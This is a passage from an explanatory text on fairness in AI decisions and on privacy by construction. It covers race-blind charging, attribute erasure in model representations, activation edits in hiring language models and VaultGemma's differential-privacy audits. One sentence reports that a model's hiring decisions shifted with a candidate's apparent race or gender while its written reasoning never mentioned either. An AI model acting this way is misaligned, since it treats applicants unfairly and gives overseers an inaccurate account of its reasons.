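Sometimes nobody knows what the proxy is. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which doctors could not do. On X-rays, the networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Differences in body mass or disease did not explain the results. If a hospital deleted race from its records, its X-rays would still contain this information, because the hospital can't remove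 a pattern that nobody has identified.

A model that can infer a protected attribute may still not use it. The data-processing inequality sets an upper limit on how much a score can reveal about the attribute, but the score may reveal less. Chen and Xiao found that any shared effect of minority background on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100, even though the models could usually identify the background. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that models favored résumés with markers typical of Chinese and Caucasian men.

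The testing method may explain part of this disagreement. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés and forbade ties, the models mostly chose whichever came first. One comparison with the Anglo versions then gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and averaged over both orders, so this problem is less likely to explain their results. But Chen and Xiao's test was not very sensitive. Their candidates all met every mandatory requirement and most models shortlisted everyone, so we can learn little from it about borderline applicants.

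When proxies for race and gender appear throughout the text like this, a developer who controls the model's weights can also try to edit its activations, the numbers it computes internally, to remove information about those attributes.

### Race-blind charging

California now restricts the information prosecutors see when they first decide whether to charge a suspect. Under a state law passed in 2022 and in effect since 2025, they make this decision after reading a police report without names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, or descriptions of skin color. They then review the full file and must document any change of decision. *Justice without Sight?*, a law review article, notes that offices may exempt some crimes, such as homicides and hate crimes.

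In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) studied bc2, a program they developed to redact police reports. Prosecutors used it for at least 119,030 cases in 2025. It relies on a language model, GPT-4.1, because a police report has no single field to delete. The program has to recognize, for example, whether "Will" is a name or a verb, and whether "black" describes a person or a car. Whether the information the prosecutor sees is actually restricted therefore depends on the language model's learned behavior, and only testing can show how well that works.

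The team tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from around the United States. After redaction, 3.3% still contained something that California requires offices to remove. The program also removes locations and further physical details, and by this broader standard it missed something in 6.7%. An earlier version had missed something in 30%, partly because it did not consistently recognize abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which had caught every name in the Japanese experiment, missed at least one name in 66.6% of the police reports. The Japanese prompts gave the candidate's name on a labeled line, whereas a police report can mention many people anywhere in pages of narrative.

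Even perfect redaction leaves clues to a suspect's race. The team had a language model rate racial cues, such as names, clothing and cars, in 1,445 reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the suspect was non-White. To imitate perfect redaction, they left out the ratings for cues it would have removed. The AUC values below compare suspects within the same county.

| Information left in the report | AUC |
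|---|---|
| Everything | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redactions required by law | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's additional redactions | 0.627 |
| Little more than the county and the alleged offenses | 0.529 |

The legally required redactions leave much information about race, and bc2's additional ones remove about 43% of what remains above the last row. For example, bc2 removes location, which the law allows prosecutors to see and which is much like the postal area in the loan example. Redacting more would eventually remove facts that a prosecutor needs, such as a witness's exact words, which may reveal dialect but are also evidence. A language model produced the ratings, and an experienced prosecutor might be better or worse at guessing race.

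So far there is no good evidence that blinding changes charging decisions. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) compared cases with and without a blind first review in an earlier pilot at one American district attorney's office. After adjusting for differences between the cases, it estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.4. That range includes substantial decreases and increases. The comparison was not fully random, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review. The office had also shown little sign of treating suspects differently by race before the pilot, which left little for blinding to correct.

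Blinding the first review can't guarantee that race has no effect on the final decision, because prosecutors can see the suspect's race in the second review. In the pilot, their final decisions differed from their blind ones in 144 of 416 cases. Photos, video and new reports may explain many of these changes, but race could also have influenced some.

Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that a larger, randomized trial had recently concluded, but they did not give its results. *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview published before the trial ended by Arnold Ventures, one of its funders, describes how a simulated coin flip assigns each incoming case to ordinary or race-blind review. Walia and colleagues also warn that where most suspects come from one disadvantaged group, prosecutors who can't see race may assume that every suspect belongs to it, and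 treat everyone equally but worse.

### Should the decision-maker see the attribute?

One argument for blinding is that it is easy. Deleting a name field requires no access to the model's weights, and it removes the direct effect of the name. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a recommendation by Gaebler and colleagues to remove names as a baseline safeguard when language models screen applicants. Some evidence from human decisions also supports blinding. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention studies in which blind auditions helped women win places in orchestras and anonymous résumés led to more interviews for women and minorities. The benefit of anonymous résumés disappeared at the interview stage, where employers could see who the candidates were.

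Hiding a protected attribute can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that an employer may give less weight to a bad signal, such as a gap in employment, for minority candidates who have faced more obstacles. An employer who can't see that a candidate belongs to a minority can't make this allowance.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues developed a general version of this objection in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). They define fairness as treating similar people similarly. In their formal version, d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and the decision-maker M gives each person a probability of each outcome. M is fair if, for every pair of people,

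D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Two people who are nearly alike for the purpose of a job must therefore have nearly the same chance of getting it. But the same fact can mean different things in different groups, so an accurate d may have to take group into account.

One of their examples concerns two groups whose cultures steer talented students toward different subjects. To illustrate, suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them strong. In group A, 40 of the strong applicants studied engineering and 10 studied finance, while 10 of the weaker ones studied engineering and 40 studied finance. In group B the subjects are reversed. An employer can interview 100 people and sees only what each applicant studied.

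If the employer interviews everyone who studied finance, 50 people from each group get an interview, so the decisions are independent of group. But the interviewees include 40 strong applicants from group B and only 10 from group A. Interviewing the engineers instead gives 40 strong applicants from A and only 10 from B. An employer who also sees each applicant's group can interview the engineers from A and the finance graduates from B, and 80 of the 100 will be strong, 40 from each group.

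This policy has the same form as the matching rule in the loan example, with subjects in place of postal areas. It treats equally strong applicants from the two groups alike, but it fails functional invariance completely. To use it, the employer must know how talent and subject are related in each group. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable d is the hardest part of their proposal. If the employer were wrong about a group, the policy would produce the kind of discrimination that blinding prevents.

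In some settings, the law may determine whether a decision can take a protected attribute into account. In the United States, a prosecutor whose charging decision is motivated by a suspect's race violates the Constitution, whatever the reason for considering it. The prosecutor's office can still keep a record of race while hiding it from the person or model making the decision. The bank also needs a record of applicants' groups to discover that it approves 54% of one group and 36% of the other.

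## Can a protected attribute be removed from a model's internal representation?

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called a representation, and the later layers work only from that list. If a developer could remove all information about a protected attribute from the representation, then by the data-processing inequality, nothing the later layers compute from it could reveal the attribute, whatever their weights. Unlike redacting names, this would also remove the information carried by proxies that nobody has identified.

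### Testing what a representation contains

To find out whether a representation contains an attribute, researchers train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the representation alone. They then test the probe on people who were not in its training data. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, trained networks to detect edema, a build-up of fluid, on chest X-rays. The networks never received the patients' sex, but a probe predicted it from their representations with an AUC of 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5.

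If a probe can predict the attribute from the model's internal representation, the information is present, though the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be there, because a stronger probe might find it. For example, a small neural network can find a pattern that a linear probe misses, since a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Methods for removing an attribute differ mainly in which kinds of probe they protect against.

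### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, an encoder produces the representation, a classifier uses it for the task, and an adversary tries to predict the attribute from it. Training adjusts the encoder so that the classifier does well and the adversary does badly.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) tested three such methods on Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. It attacked each representation with the kind of adversary used in its training and then with a different kind. The last row shows the paper's own method, described below.

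| Method | Task accuracy | Attribute recovered by the training adversary | Attribute recovered by another adversary | Provable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

MaxEnt-ARL appeared to remove the attribute completely, because its own adversary guessed it no better than a coin toss would. But when an attacker added a simple preprocessing step, it recovered the attribute 85% of the time. LAFTR was trained against an adversary with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons, while the attacker used three layers of 200 neurons each.

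Stronger training adversaries would not fully solve the problem, because the training itself is unstable. Balunović and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional example in which an encoder can hide the group perfectly and still allow almost perfect accuracy on the task, but adversarial training rarely found such an encoder in 100 runs. Adversarial training is therefore a trained mitigation, and its success depends on which attacks the testers try.

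### Exact erasure against linear readers

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula that edits a trained model's representations so that no linear predictor can recover the attribute better than a constant guess. They proved that this protection holds exactly when every group has the same average representation. When those averages are equal, a linear predictor's average output is the same for every group, so it can't have a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, the type developers commonly use to train classifiers.

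For a representation x with overall average μ, the edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x. Of all edits that apply a linear map, add a constant, and make the averages equal, this one changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance.

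A nonlinear classifier may still recover the protected attribute completely. Suppose the representation is a single number. In group A, half the people have the value 2 and half have −2, while everyone in group B has 0. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, yet a program that squares the number identifies everyone's group. If the groups are the same size, even a simple cutoff that guesses "A" for values above 1 and "B" otherwise is right 75% of the time. The theorem limits a linear predictor's expected loss, not the accuracy of a cutoff. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC, and its tests of erased representations include nonlinear attackers.

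The guarantee can also hold while a classifier remains biased. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of BERT, an early Google language model, and used the edited representations to predict people's professions from short biographies. They measured the gap in the rate of correct predictions between women and men in the same profession. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE equalizes the average representations of women and men over all biographies, but the averages within a single profession can still differ.

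Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information is computationally intractable, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and removing it might be as hard as breaking the encryption. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover the attribute after earlier nonlinear methods had been applied, and proposed a stronger method. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a method whose theoretical guarantee depends on stated conditions about the whole population.

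### A limit on every reader

Fair normalizing flows, the method in the last row of the table, limit what any reader can recover. A normalizing flow is a network whose steps are all reversible, so anyone who knows how common each input is can calculate exactly how common each output is. Balunović and colleagues give each group its own flow and train the two flows so that their outputs have nearly the same distribution but remain useful for the task. Once both distributions are known, the best possible reader guesses the group in which a given representation is more common.

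Let Δ be the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that pass any yes-or-no test of the representation. Suppose a reader guesses "A" for a share a of group A and a share b of group B. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is

(a + (1 − b))/2 = (1 + a − b)/2 ≤ (1 + Δ)/2.

On Adult, Δ was about 0.22, which gives the limit of 61.1%. The strongest attack the team tried reached 59.6%.

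This limit holds for every later classifier, whatever its weights, but only for one pair of trained flows and one population. The team also had to estimate how common each input is in each group. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the true Δ is at most ε above the calculated one, but developers often cannot compute ε.

The encoder also has to know each person's group. For data with a limited number of possible values, Balunović and colleagues prove that the best reversible encoding ranks the values by how common they are in each group and matches them by rank. In the town from the loan example, 80% of group A live in North and 80% of group B live in South, so North for group A and South for group B get one code, and the other two combinations get another. In both groups 80% of people have the first code, so Δ is zero and no reader can guess a person's group from the code better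 than chance. A bank that approves everyone with the first code is using the matching rule, under which changing an applicant's group entry flips the decision. The encoding achieves statistical independence by giving up functional invariance. It also makes predictions less accurate when the matched people differ in the outcome the bank wants to predict.

### What independence does to decisions

Parikh and colleagues asked what successfully removing a protected attribute would imply for fairness. They distinguish two kinds of independence. Overall independence means that the representation has the same distribution in every group. Independence within outcomes means that, among people with the same true outcome, the representation has the same distribution in every group. Their proofs mostly combine known results.

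Overall independence means that the representations have the same distribution in both groups. If the later layers and the cutoff do not depend on group membership, the scores also have the same distribution in both groups, so any cutoff selects the same share of each.

A model that flags the same share of each group must make errors if the groups' true rates differ. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease, and the model flags a share s of each group. If s is larger than the share of a group who are ill, the model must flag some healthy people, and if s is smaller, it must miss some ill people. The error rate in each group is therefore at least the difference between s and the share who are ill.

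| Share flagged in each group | Lowest possible error rate in A | Lowest possible error rate in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 35% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Flagging fewer than 20% or more than 50% makes the sum larger. In general, if π₀ and π₁ are the outcome rates in the two groups and e₀ and e₁ are the error rates, then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

No amount of training data or computing power can remove this limit. The developer can only choose how to divide the errors between the groups. Flagging 50% of each group causes false alarms in group B, and flagging 20% misses cases in group A.

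Independence within outcomes avoids this problem. It gives equal error rates, meaning that the model flags the same share of ill people in each group and the same share of healthy people in each group. A perfect diagnosis satisfies this condition, since it flags all ill people and no healthy ones, but it also reveals something about group membership. If the groups are the same size, guessing "A" for everyone who is ill and "B" for everyone else is right 65% of the time, so a probe that beats chance may be detecting only the disease.

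Overall independence can also break when the population changes. If the disease becomes more common in one group, that group's mix of ill and healthy representations changes, and the two groups' distributions no longer match. Independence within outcomes still holds, as long as the model represents ill and healthy people in each group the same way as before. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data where the groups had equal outcome rates and tested them on data where the rates differed. The gap in selection rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19 in models trained for overall independence. In those trained for independence within outcomes, the gap in error rates went from 0.05 to 0.03.

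### Enforcing independence in practice

The team ran 1,800 experiments on five tabular datasets and 60 on two chest X-ray tasks. In some, they removed half of the positive examples from the group with fewer, to widen the gap in outcome rates. After this change, 6% of women and 31% of men in the Adult training data were high earners. The table shows results with these examples removed and fair normalizing flows at or near their strongest setting. The error-rate gap compares people from the two groups who have the same true outcome.

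| Dataset | Independence enforced | Selection gap | Error-rate gap | Task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Adult | overall | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Adult | within outcomes | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | none | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Dutch census | overall | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Dutch census | within outcomes | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Edema on X-rays | none | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
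| Edema on X-rays | overall | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Edema on X-rays | within outcomes | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

On Adult, enforcing overall independence almost eliminated the selection gap, but it increased the error-rate gap and made the model much less accurate. The error-rate gap rose on four of the five tabular datasets. It fell on the fifth, COMPAS, which concerns reoffending, and on both X-ray tasks. These exceptions are consistent with the theory. In theory, a useful model cannot exactly satisfy both overall independence and equal error rates when outcome rates differ between groups, but an ordinary model may start with a larger error-rate gap than it has after independence is enforced.

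The size of the gap also depends on the cutoff. The team chose cutoffs that balanced the two kinds of error. With a standard cutoff of 0.5, overall independence reduced the error-rate gap on Adult from 0.39 to 0.06. This happened because the model then predicted a high income for very few people, and a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap.

None of these models reached exact independence. The strongest probe still had an AUC of 0.58 on Adult, down from 0.93, and 0.62 and 0.64 on the X-ray tasks. Several other methods removed far less. After adversarial training on the X-rays, sex was still recoverable with an AUC of about 0.95, and a version designed for independence within outcomes did no better. In a smaller comparison on edema, the team tried 51 configurations of various methods, with one training run each. The probe's AUC was 0.96 on the ordinary model, still 0.96 after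 LEACE, and 0.83 to 0.88 after LEOPARD, a nonlinear method. When the team transformed the representations nonlinearly before applying LEACE, linear probes fell to near chance, but nonlinear ones still reached 0.83 to 0.91. Obliviator reduced the probe to chance, but the AUC for predicting edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. Parikh and colleagues caution that this comparison does not show that any method fails in general.

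In the adversarial experiments, fairness gaps sometimes shrank even though probes could still recover sex, so a smaller gap does not show that the attribute is gone. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the benefits earlier studies attributed to removing demographic information may have come from removing only part of it.

### Editing directions in a language model

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applies this idea to language models that screen job applicants. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés for technology jobs, changing only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. In a simple test, the warnings seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero.

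The researchers then added realistic details about the employer, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same warnings in place, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favoring Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The gaps remained when the researchers deleted all diversity-related language from the company description. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

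Instead of rewording the warning, the team edited the activations of four open-weight models. The edit has four steps at each layer:

1. Run the model on prompts about people from two groups, such as Black and White, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction u.
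3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and let b be the midpoint.
4. Whenever the model runs, move every activation v to the midpoint along that direction: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If one group averages 3 and the other averages 1, the edit sets the position to 2 for everyone. The team applied this edit to race and gender together, at every token in every layer.

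After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit carried over to real résumés and new instructions, even though the team had found the directions using a separate set of artificial prompts. It also greatly reduced bias based on a proxy: models had favored anonymous résumés that mentioned a link to a historically Black college over those that mentioned a mostly White college of similar standing.

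The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in the simple test, but in the realistic test Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this 13.5-point increase seems too large for that, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate to the higher group's would add only 6 points to the overall rate, or 12 if race and gender each had such a gap.

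The edit falls between a structural guarantee and a trained mitigation. For a single direction u, every edited activation has, by construction, the same position along u whatever the input, so that coordinate can no longer carry information. This requires no further training and does not depend on the model following an instruction. But the direction comes from example prompts and one set of weights, and the model may also represent race in other directions or nonlinearly. The evidence that hiring decisions no longer depend on race therefore comes from testing.

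LEACE's guarantee does not cover Karvonen and Marks's edit. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a direction is a special case of LEACE when the activations have an average of zero and equal variance in every direction, but real activations rarely meet these conditions. Karvonen and Marks also rescale the difference between the groups before removing it, so their edit does not in general make the group averages equal. They mention that Nguyen and Tan earlier erased race-related information from two smaller models, which reduced bias by only about half and carried over poorly to other prompts.

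### Shortcuts and useful information

The main argument for removing an attribute is that it stops the model from using the attribute as a shortcut. An X-ray model might learn that edema is more common among men in its training data and raise every man's edema score, instead of relying on signs of fluid in the lungs. If the representation contains no information about sex, the later layers can't do this. Removal also helps an organization that shares representations with others, because it limits how much any recipient can discriminate, deliberately or by accident.

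Parikh and colleagues accept that shortcuts are a danger. All their ordinary models encoded group more strongly than accurate prediction required. On the tabular datasets, making the representation independent of group within each outcome usually removed some of this excess while lowering the task AUC by no more than 0.03. The researchers object to removing all information about group, because when a disease is more common in one group, a representation with no information about group must also lose information about the disease.

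Independence within outcomes has drawbacks too. If ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, the model must give patients of different severity the same representation, and a doctor can no longer read severity from it. Predicted risks can also become misleading. On the Adult dataset, the average difference between predicted and actual rates of high income was about 2 points larger for one sex than for the other under ordinary training, 15 points larger with independence within outcomes, and 23 points larger with overall independence.

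Parikh and colleagues recommend avoiding overall independence unless the groups have nearly equal outcome rates. A developer who needs equal selection or error rates can often get them by adjusting the scores or cutoffs, without changing the representation. On the Dutch census data, making only the final score independent of group reduced the selection gap to about 0.01, as did changing the whole representation, but the task AUC was 0.81 with the first method and 0.71 with the second.

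## What does privacy by construction guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, including names, addresses and other private details. A developer can delete the private records it finds, but it will not find them all. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the trained model.

### A limit on the effect of one record

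Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Suppose a hospital could train a model twice, once with a certain patient's record and once without it. Training is differentially private if both runs produce any given kind of model with nearly the same probability. In the form used by *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

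Pr[A(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₁) ∈ O] + δ

for all datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in one record, and for every set O of possible results.

ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities to e^ε, which is about 7.4 when ε = 2. If a model trained without the patient's record has a 1% chance of printing the patient's diagnosis, a model trained with it has at most a 7.4% chance plus δ (delta), which is roughly the probability that the limit set by ε fails. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) calls such an event a "catastrophic privacy failure", and developers choose a very small δ to make it unlikely.

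If ε and δ were both zero, no single record could make any difference to the model. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the whole dataset could make no difference either, and the model would learn nothing. A useful model therefore needs an ε above zero.

### How private training works

For each training example, a program can compute a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that example. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and pull the weights strongly toward itself. Private gradient descent prevents this in five steps:

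1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately.
3. Clip the gradients: shrink any that is longer than a fixed length L until its length is L.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to L, and update the weights.
5. Add the privacy loss of this update to a running total.

Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, writes the update as

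θ_new = θ − η × (Σ clip(g, L) + ξ),

where θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and g for an example's gradient. The noise ξ follows a bell curve with standard deviation σL in every coordinate. Clipping has to come before the noise, because a developer can only choose enough noise to hide a record if it knows how large the record's effect can be.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model trained this way. Its σ was about 0.61, so in any one direction the noise was typically about 0.6 times the largest push a single text sequence could give. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, and when thousands of them pushed the same way, they far outweighed the noise. The model could therefore learn common patterns while the noise obscured rare ones. Drawing each batch at random from about 13 billion sequences (13 trillion tokens) added further protection,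 because a given sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being included.

Every update reveals a little about the data, and training takes many updates. Suppose each of 100,000 updates has an ε of 0.001. Simple addition gives a total of 100, which would be useless. But the losses are random and partly cancel out. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* states a theorem that limits the total for k updates to

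√(2k × ln(1/δ)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)/2.

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰ this comes to about 2.2. Developers use software that computes still tighter totals.

### Why the proof covers later attacks

The set O in the definition can be any set of models, including all those from which a particular attack would extract a patient's address. The inequality therefore limits that attack, even if someone invents it years after the model's release. An attacker may also inspect the weights or train the model further, but, as in the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from the weights can reveal more about a record than the weights do. Ganesh's analysis even covers an attacker who sees the weights after every update.

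The guarantee applies to the training procedure, and nobody can confirm it by examining the finished model. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that queries to a single released model cannot reliably measure how much the model depends on one record. Two training procedures can release identical models even though only one would have produced a different model without that record.

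An engineer therefore has to check the code, the source of random numbers and the accounting. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes several "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. The proof covers only data that passes through private training. It does not cover the data used to build VaultGemma's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the developers reused one that Google had built without differential privacy. It also does not cover confidential documents that a user or an AI agent gives the model later.

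### VaultGemma

VaultGemma has one billion weights, and its developers used private training from the start. Using it only for fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller dataset, would have left the much larger pre-training dataset unprotected. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The team tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and comparing its output with the next 50. VaultGemma never reproduced those next 50 tokens, either exactly or with up to 10% of them changed, whereas every earlier Gemma model without private training reproduced training text at a detectable rate. By the formula for clean test records, zero failures in a million tests is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in a million on text sampled the same way.

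The privacy protection made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-weight version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

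Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues describe this as the level of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design. In *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers who train privately on a fixed computing budget to use a much smaller model and much larger batches than they would without privacy.

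VaultGemma also makes more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write Wikipedia articles on science topics and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many weights, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training ended before these articles existed.

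In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. With ε at 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts even at 60 appearances. These thresholds depend on the size of the dataset, since VaultGemma learned some facts with an ε of 2. The private models also spread their probability over more possible next words, which may explain why they often give a wrong answer when they haven't learned the right one.

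### What counts as one record

Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data, called the privacy unit, can influence a model. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be part of a long document or several short documents packed together. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They say it is better to protect all of a user's data as one unit when developers can tell which data belongs to whom. Text from the web rarely comes with this information.

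The same document could also appear in VaultGemma's training data more than once, because the developers drew more often from sources they considered better. Documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times, but some could appear up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

To see what this means for a document that fits in one sequence and appears seven times, remove the copies one at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of e^ε and add another δ. After k removals,

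Pr[A(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D_k) ∈ O] + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)),

where D_k is the dataset without any of the copies. For seven copies with ε = 2, the combined epsilon is 14 and the sum gives a delta of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. A simpler version replaces each of the seven terms in the sum with the largest one, which gives a delta of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Either way, e^14 is about 1.2 million, so a result with a one-in-a-million chance without the document could be almost certain with it.

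How much protection remains depends on how hard the secret is to guess. Let κ be an attacker's best chance of guessing it from everything else they know. Che and colleagues prove that after private training, the chance of extracting it is at most

δ + e^ε × κ.

If δ is small enough to ignore, a second limit, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ), is lower for secrets that are easy to guess. The table applies these limits, with the combined ε and δ, to an attacker who gets one guess.

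| Sequences containing the secret | Combined epsilon | Yes-or-no fact | One of 1,000 equally likely values | Random ten-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 93% | 0.7% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 99.9% | 40% | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 14 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 in 7,100 |

A yes-or-no secret, such as whether someone has a disease, has weak protection even if it appears in only one sequence. A random number still has some protection with seven copies. With 13 or more copies, this bound guarantees no protection, even for a secret that nobody could guess.

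These are upper limits, and the true risk may be much lower. Ganesh notes that the generic bound for groups is unlikely to be tight for private gradient descent, and gives a method for computing a better one.

### An audit with repeated text

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on passages it was more likely to have memorized than the million Google sampled from across the training data. They argue that most of Google's passages probably appeared only once in that data. Their own test used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. The first 50 tokens of each passage have only one continuation in the Pile. They also excluded continuations that merely repeat themselves or copy the opening.

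| Model | Exact continuation, one try | Best of five tries |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |

VaultGemma's rate is about 30% below that of Gemma 2 2B. Size may explain part of this difference, since larger models tend to memorize more, but Llama 3.2 1B is about as large as VaultGemma and scored close to Gemma 2.

These results do not contradict the theorem, which limits only the effect of a single sequence. If five documents contain a passage and each appears in the training data seven times, the passage appears in at least 35 sequences. The combined epsilon is then 70, which is too large for the guarantee to limit anything. Diwan and colleagues agree that their results are consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee. They had no access to the model's training data, so they could not confirm whether it contained these passages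 or how often.

The auditors then gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for contact details for common first names. Two answers included information that matched real people. The auditors say this is "not calibrated evidence" of memorization, because they can't tell whether the information was in the training data.

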